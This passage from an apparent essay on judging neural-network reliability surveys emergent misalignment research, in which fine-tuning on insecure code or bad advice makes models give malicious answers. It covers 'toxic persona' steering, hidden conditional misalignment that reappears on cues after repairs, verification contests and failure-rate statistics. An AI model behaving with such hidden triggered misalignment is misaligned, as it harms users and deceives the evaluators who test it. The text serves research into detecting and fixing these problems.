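In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much more serious side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a rate of about 20 per cent for such answers in GPT-4o and 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

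Training on one narrow task changed the model's conduct almost everywhere, which looks like strong evidence for holism. But researchers at OpenAI then looked for a cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) first showed that training on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect as training on insecure code. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after the fine-tuning, on 44 questions likely to draw out misaligned answers.

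They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen and tested each by "steering", which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the intervention. A negative α pushes the activity in the opposite direction. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The team named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" because it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them.

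The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making it more like a villain reduces the training penalty by increasing the probability of insecure code, but it also increases the probability of everything else a villain might say. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions would later receive misaligned answers. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training produces the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

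*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had this effect. Steering also reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models to as little as 1 per cent.

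However, in two of the models, the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably suppress it. A feature can cause a behaviour without being the one that fine-tuning changed. How much a feature's activity changed also did not predict how well steering would work. So researchers can identify features that cause the behaviour, which is a form of component-level understanding, but they can't yet say how much each contributed.

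Emergent misalignment is probably not one behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, and that evidence of a stable internal signature is limited. These findings make it risky to generalise from one dataset, but they do not explain why steering with selected features worked in several families of models when steering with random features did not.

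### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Emergent misalignment may be harder to reverse than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead cut the score to 0.5 per cent, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than fine-tuning on secure code did. *An Emergent Mirage* found that very fast reversals in its own experiments were largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

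Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass the usual tests after such a repair and still be misaligned. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could then answer the standard questions well, but they gave misaligned answers again when the prompt resembled the original coding task.

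Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. The team combined insecure code with ordinary conversations, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Misaligned answers, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
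| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be non-technical. The team also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

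They also tested "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that it does not learn the behaviour as a general habit. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar statements, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring it back. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. One of the original controls had the same weakness, as GPT-4.1 models trained on "educational" insecure code became misaligned when the test questions included cues from that training.

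These repairs are useful because they make bad behaviour rarer, but they resemble Jain and colleagues' wrappers. Like a climate model tuned to the twentieth century, they may look correct until someone tests them under other conditions.

Looking inside the network may help to expose such a repair. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed bad examples with good ones, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in models trained on 5 per cent insecure code. The two teams used different mixtures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the feature may have been responding to a change that the standard questions did not detect.

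### Whether early training becomes entrenched

None of these side effects shows entrenchment in Wimsatt's sense, which would require later learning to depend on something the network learned early.

The closest match is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, saved at different stages of its initial training, to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but more than 2 per cent worse on several standard tests afterwards.

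To find out why, the team trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. Noise of the same size did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Wimsatt's idea predicts this growing sensitivity, except that it appeared in the weights in general and not in any one component. The team did not see the decline after fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

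The order of training can also matter. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mostly on English. These models predicted English less well than models that had started with it. Some of the gap may reflect practice, since the second group trained on English throughout, although Harwani and Zheng say that each half of the training was largely long enough for the models to converge. In small image networks, bad early data did lasting harm to narrow networks but almost none to wide ones. Replacing some early training steps with steps on the later data reduced the harm in language models.

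Other effects of early training survive later training without obstructing it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. A model switched from German to French soon did hardly better on German than on scrambled audio. But its lowest layers kept traces of German, and it relearned the language in 14 per cent fewer steps than a model trained only on French needed to learn it. Replacing those layers with the French-only model's layers removed much of the advantage.

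Plantinga and colleagues call this entrenchment, and argue that the low layers persist because higher ones depend on them. Yet the early training in German barely affected the model's accuracy in French, which reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the French-only model. The experiment shows that early learning can last, but not that it prevents later correction.

Similar effects appear in language models:

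- In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data before ordinary text improved later question answering, but training on it afterwards brought no average improvement.
- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose early data included positive text about AI stayed better aligned than others, even after identical fine-tuning that included 2.15 million conversations.
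- *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the timing of safety data affected how well safe behaviour survived later fine-tuning on mathematics.

Earlier training still affects a model after fine-tuning. But the direct evidence that early learning obstructs later learning comes mostly from small models, and the effect often weakens as models get larger.

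### Starting again

Neural networks differ most clearly from climate models when a developer decides to start again. A climate centre may be unable to rewrite an old module because other people's code depends on it, whereas a company can delete all of a network's weights and train a new network without the faulty reward. The company can also check what went differently, because researchers can record every weight throughout training and repeat the experiment, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

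Training a large model takes so much time and money that a developer may prefer a kludge, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A newly trained model can also still pick up behaviour from older models if its training data contains their answers. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's fine-tuning data. Developers can filter out such examples only if they know what to look for.

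## Networks built to have checkable parts, and proofs about networks

A developer training a new network can choose a structure that forces it into parts people can check. Developers can also prove mathematically that a network will behave in a certain way, and they may not need to know what its parts do. Neither approach requires searching a finished network for its parts, but so far both work mainly for small networks or narrow properties.

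### Training with most weights at zero

A neuron in an ordinary language model can have thousands of connections, and any of them might matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. (A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers with layers of neurons.) Training was ordinary except that, after each update, the program kept the largest weights in each layer's tables, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

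The team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a search procedure to look for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average output. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the team removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

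The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. These components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to go through them all.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Because a long list dilutes this average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would sometimes close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

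However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. In models of a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in small models, the circuits for harder tasks included components that also did other jobs.

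The team also tried to explain an existing ordinary model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activity and the ordinary model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

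### Whether the small circuits are real

Circuits found in sparse models can be misleading in the same ways as other circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. Drori then ran the search procedure on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet the procedure found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

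In another test, Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, in which the right pronoun matched the first name. The complete model was also right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits almost always got those sentences wrong. These circuits probably relied on a shortcut that the complete model did not depend on, such as choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori attributes this to the search procedure, not to sparse training. The test was also harsher than OpenAI's in one respect, because Drori set the removed components to zero instead of to their averages.

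Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026) studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage on new text, and if restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply undid no more than 25 per cent.

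| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, and they suggest that sparsity makes a single weight about six times as likely to have a describable function. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed.

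Limiting how many neurons are active at once may reduce performance less than limiting how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They had a language model describe some of the neurons, then use the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 50 per cent for guessing. Their measurements suggest that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 has little effect on performance if the layer is also made about 2.3 times wider. Nobody knows whether this would hold for a large model.

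Because the team knew this model's parts in advance, they could use it to test the tools that look for parts in other models. They scored how closely each tool's features matched the real neurons, with 1 as a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder, which learns only to rebuild a layer's output, scored 0.47, and a transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's whole calculation, scored 0.71.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller, ordinary layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. So superposition can happen when a network has to fit many features into few neurons. But the team forced the smaller layer to compress something that was already sparse, so the result does not settle the dispute with Nick Cammarata, who thinks ordinary neurons are mostly readable.

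### Building in a law of physics

Some climate scientists build a known law into a network and let it learn the rest from training. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe work by Beucler and colleagues on networks that replace a climate model's convection scheme. Real convection moves energy and water without creating or destroying them, but an ordinary network trained on examples isn't constrained to conserve them.

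A layer in a network can enforce conservation. As a simplified example, suppose a network has to divide 10 units of energy among three processes, and the right answer is 4.0, 3.0 and 3.0. An ordinary network might predict 4.2, 3.1 and 3.4, which add up to 10.7 units, more than the 10 available. In the constrained design, the network predicts only the first two numbers, and a final layer calculates the third as 10 − 4.2 − 3.1 = 2.7. The total is then exactly 10, whatever the weights are.

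Beucler and colleagues compared a network with no constraints, one penalized during training for breaking conservation laws, and one with the laws built into its layers. In a climate like the one in the training data, the unconstrained network made the smallest errors. In a climate 4 degrees warmer, the other two did better. On a scale where zero means perfect conservation, the unconstrained network scored 458 in the first climate and about 300,000 in the warmer one. The network with built-in laws scored about a billionth in both.

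The penalised network also did well in the warmer climate, so good performance there did not require a checkable part. O'Loughlin and colleagues prefer the built-in version because scientists can identify the layer that makes it conserve energy, and know that it will do so in any climate.

A part with a known purpose is also easier to repair. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of a weather-forecasting network whose forecasts became unstable beyond ten days. Its designers traced the problem to a component that breaks weather patterns into waves. The component used mathematics meant for a flat surface, which caused trouble near the poles. The designers replaced it with a version made for a sphere, and the forecasts then stayed stable for up to a year.

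### Whether training undoes the design

If Johannes Lenhard is right, modules will lose their independence once modellers tune them together. The conservation layer itself is safe from this because training does not change the subtraction, but the numbers that go into it are not. In the example, the first two predictions are too high by a total of 0.3, so the third comes out 0.3 too low. The errors cancel, as they did in the tuned climate model that got the right total from a wrong warming effect and a wrong cooling effect. Checking only that energy is conserved would not reveal them.

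In sparse networks, too, the training program limits the number of connections after every update, so training can't bring the rest back. But the program doesn't limit what the remaining connections do, and Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several components. Lenhard's prediction therefore fails for properties that designers fix in the structure, but it remains plausible for the jobs they hope the parts will learn. None of these studies followed a network through years of revision by different people, which is when Lenhard expects kludges to do the most damage.

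### What a proof about a network establishes

Computer scientists already prove things about ordinary programs and simulations. Mahmood (2013), in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*, for example, uses such methods to check whether a simulation assembled from ready-made components meets its written requirements. For a neural network f, a typical proof establishes a statement of this form:

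for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) is in the set Y

X might contain every image whose brightness values each differ by at most one level from those in a particular photograph of a cat, and Y every output in which "cat" has the highest score. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. Each can go up one level, go down one or stay the same, so there are about 3³⁰⁷² such images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all at once.

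The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has a single input x between 0 and 1, and its first layer copies x into two neurons, a and b. Each later layer also has two neurons, which calculate

new a = 2a − b
new b = 2b − a

and replace any negative result with zero. Since a and b both start as x, and 2x − x = x, both neurons equal x in every layer. They can never exceed 1.

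Interval bounds miss this because the method records a range for each neuron but not that a and b are always equal. If each ranges from 0 to 1, the method gives 2a − b an upper bound of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. In the next layer, the bound is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4.

| Layer | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 8 |
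| 11 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1,024 |

The bounds are correct because they contain the true values, but they double with every layer. They can be used to prove that the output stays below 3 in the two-layer network but not in the three-layer one, although it is true of both.

One remedy is to divide the input range into pieces and calculate bounds for each. With four equal pieces, the highest bound at layer 3 falls from 4 to 2. But dividing all 3,072 values of an image this way would create too many pieces to check, so a program has to choose what to split. A program can also record how each neuron depends on the input, which in this example would show that both neurons equal x. But in real networks, many neurons output zero for some inputs and not for others, so the program has to approximate or consider the cases separately.

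### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results of a yearly contest in which researchers compare their verification programs. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program had to prove the property or find an input that broke it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines splitting with bounds that depend on the input. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

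The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image-recognition network, appeared in only 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. GPT-3 has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as that network. Attention layers add another difficulty because they are harder to bound than ordinary layers. That benchmark's tasks for image-recognition transformers used networks with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. These networks labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

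Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but many of its answers still lack a guarantee. One such network in the contest labelled 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 per cent of the images that the label would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to two brightness levels. A similar network labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and for 35.5 per cent there was proof that the label would stay correct under changes of up to eight levels.

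The programs that produce the proofs can also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and the program in fourth place did it 94 times. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can matter when a result is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues would like every program to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

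None of this requires anyone to know what a neuron is for, but a network's internal structure still affects how hard a proof is. One of the contest's benchmarks uses a network rewritten to be harder to verify while giving exactly the same outputs. Since the way a network is arranged can make a proof harder, knowing the arrangement might make a proof easier.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

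Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each model across all possible lists. They judged each proof by how much computation it took and how close this minimum came to the model's real accuracy.

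For example, suppose a model takes lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the work grows 64-fold with every extra number in the list. If someone thinks that the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, a program can check the claim about attention by comparing every pair of values, which takes at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons. It can then check how strongly the model copies each value and calculate the worst result that any combination could produce. The number of pairs stays the same even for lists of ten numbers, of which there are more than a billion billion.

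A wrong explanation does not lead to a false guarantee, because the program checks each step against the model's actual weights. If the model does not attend to the largest number, the program can't guarantee much. Backup components also can't cause the kind of mistake they cause in circuit tests, because the guarantee covers the complete network and has to allow for everything in it.

Gross and colleagues found that more understanding of a network gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This is unusually direct evidence that knowing about a network's parts is useful, because it measures the benefit in computation saved and accuracy guaranteed. They call the evidence preliminary. Their models had no layers of ordinary neurons, the proofs produced no notable new insights, and the team could not do much to shorten the part of the proofs that deals with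 copying.

Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation of how a network works, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Anani and colleagues, whose certified circuits come with a guarantee about changes to the data, mention a 2026 project by Hadad and colleagues that is closer to ordinary verification because it certifies that a given circuit stays faithful to the network when the input changes slightly. Nobody has yet produced a compact proof of how a large language model performs.

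### The part that nobody can explain

The main obstacle, according to Gross and colleagues, is "compounding structureless errors". A trained network never matches an explanation exactly, and the differences look like noise. Because they have no pattern, a proof can't summarise them briefly and must allow for all of them doing as much harm as possible at once.

Suppose an explanation shows that the right answer leads by 10 points, but leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.2. In the worst case they all subtract, for a total of 20 points, which is more than the lead, so the proof fails. But if the effects are independent and equally likely to add or subtract, they will usually add up to only about 2 points in either direction. At least 75 of the 100 would have to subtract to cancel the lead, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3.5 million. Worst-case bounds get even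 looser in a deep network, because later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones.

The Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton works, has proposed replacing proofs with heuristic estimates. Researchers making such an estimate assume that quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revise it. In the example, they would estimate that the right answer is almost certain to win. If someone then pointed out that 80 of the effects all turn negative whenever a text contains a certain phrase, the estimate would have to account for this. Gross and colleagues also suggest considering typical cases instead of worst cases.

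This might make it possible to say something useful about much larger networks, but an estimate can be wrong in a way that a proof can't. The assumption that effects are unrelated is most dangerous in the cases that worry testers, such as a model trained to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. Because training adjusts all the weights together, there is good reason to expect some of the leftover effects to be related. Finding those relationships again requires studying the parts and how they interact.

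### Proving the right thing

Even a perfect proof covers only the inputs and outputs that someone specified. A written label stuck on an apple fooled the image-recognition network CLIP. A guarantee that tiny changes to each pixel don't affect the network's output would not have helped, because a label changes some pixels a lot. Researchers could try to prove that labels make no difference, but they would first have to think of labels and then describe every possible one mathematically.

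One of the contest's benchmarks involves a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark adds a second network that generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof then covers every view that the second network can generate from inputs within set ranges. It does not cover a real taxiway that looks different, for example because of snow.

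In another benchmark, about chatbots, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proofs show that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around several versions of the same sentence. They don't cover the language model, which determines whether another wording of the question would also fall inside the box.

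A system can also fail even when each output of the network controlling it is acceptable. The verification contest mostly tests networks by themselves, but Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a companion contest for systems in which a network's output affects its next input, as when it steers a vehicle. Proofs about these systems come closer to what users care about, but they depend on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and someone has to validate that model against the real world.

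For a general-purpose language model, the hardest step may be writing down the property to be proved. Nobody has a mathematical definition of answers that would help someone carry out an attack, because the same instructions can be harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another. Developers could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and prove that the first never produces one that the second would flag, but they would still have to check whether the second network identifies harmful answers correctly.

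## What testing the whole system can and cannot establish

People can often recognise a harmful answer even though they cannot define one mathematically. When developers cannot produce a proof, they can therefore test a language model as a whole by running it on many inputs and having people or other programs judge the outputs. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble real use.

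### Adequate models and reliable processes

Medicine has long relied on tests of the whole system. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane explained how it reduces pain and inflammation. Regulators approve a new drug mainly because it worked in trials on patients, and they do not require a complete explanation of how it works.

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, not whether it is accurate in every part. A model is adequate if people who use it in a certain way, under certain conditions, are very likely to achieve their purpose. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels at particular places within 48 hours. Their model is adequate if they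 would nearly always get this right using their normal methods in a climate like today's. The same model might be inadequate for forecasters who estimate the starting conditions differently, because it might amplify errors that the first group's method avoids.

A model's adequacy for one purpose is little evidence that it is adequate for another. According to the conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other variables.

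On this view, errors that cancel out are not always a defect. The tuned model that overestimated both a warming and a cooling effect was adequate for calculating their total under the original conditions, but not after the warming effect doubled. Parker accepts that this makes it hard to judge one component at a time.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, explain why people can be justified in believing a simulation's result even though nobody can follow every step of the calculation. Their view, called computational reliabilism, is that the belief is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine is a reason to expect another, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a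 bad machine.

Durán and Formanek list four grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result because of something they have in common
- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts, which they consider weak on its own

They add that scientists need reasons to trust these grounds too. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general. The view requires more than trusting outputs, since verification involves checking the code. But a trained network's weights have no specification, so trust in the network depends more on validation and past performance.

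The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that "most of the time" may not be good enough. Suppose a face-recognition program used by the police has always identified the right suspect, and then it identifies an innocent person. Its accuracy has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks that one such error can be reason enough to stop trusting it. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that these errors occur when a ground for trust was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of its examples is the software error that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket. The faulty module had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, and engineers reused it without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's different flight path.

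### How much a clean record shows

Suppose testers run a model n times, on inputs drawn independently and at random from its intended use, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, they can set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives

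p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure in n trials. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, they therefore need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
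|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower, even zero. The same arithmetic applies to medicines. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale.

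A thousand failures a day would hardly matter if they were spelling mistakes, but they would be disastrous if they were working instructions for a weapon.

### The lesson of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that could crash an airliner. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

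In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it will run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. That is more than a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

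Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a period without failures. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will last another 1,000. To be 99 per cent confident that it will get through a ten-hour flight, an observer would need to have seen it run for 990 hours without a failure. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the same flight, the figure is again about ten billion hours. Observers can be more confident only if they start with strong evidence of another kind.

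Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find than the one before, and removing it improves reliability less.

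Testers could save time by running the software faster than it runs in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives only one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, would need 1.3 years of testing. Faster testing did not help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, but it does help with language models, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that cheap computers had made much larger tests possible, and that testers now had more reason to worry about whether they could trust the test equipment and the method of checking answers.

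That worry is serious for language models. A person marking one answer per minute would need almost six years without a break to mark three million answers, so developers often use another model instead. If the marking model never detects one type of failure, three million clean trials provide no evidence about that type.

### Testing the parts and multiplying

Engineers hoped to avoid these enormous tests by building a reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same job, and the system goes wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each program fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, the system fails about three times in a trillion inputs. Engineers could then test each program for a reasonable time and calculate the reliability of the whole system.

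The calculation holds only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish that they do. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. In a year of testing, the engineers would probably see no joint failures, assume that the programs were independent, and conclude that the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it really was. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

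One reason two programs can fail together more often than chance would predict is that some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs. Both would fail on only 0.0025 per cent of inputs if their failures were unrelated, but because all the failures fall among the hard inputs, both fail on 0.25 per cent, which is 100 times as often. The same problem can arise when developers use one language model to catch another's mistakes, especially if both were trained on similar text.

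This is a statistical version of Lenhard and Winsberg's concern about climate models. Even if engineers can test each part separately, they may not be able to work out how reliable the whole is, because that depends on how the parts' failures are related.

### When a clean record is misleading

The 3/n rule holds only if the testers chose the model before they saw the test results. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, each of which fails 1.5 times in 1,000 uses, and tests each version 3,000 times. Any one version has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one will is about two in three. If the developer releases that version and relies on the 3/n rule, they will wrongly conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Another 3,000 trials on new inputs would almost certainly reveal the mistake.

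Test data can also influence a model indirectly, even if nobody used the data in training. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that most research on image recognition uses a few popular sets of images for testing. Researchers who read about which designs do well on those images may copy the designs, and the images are then no longer a fresh test.

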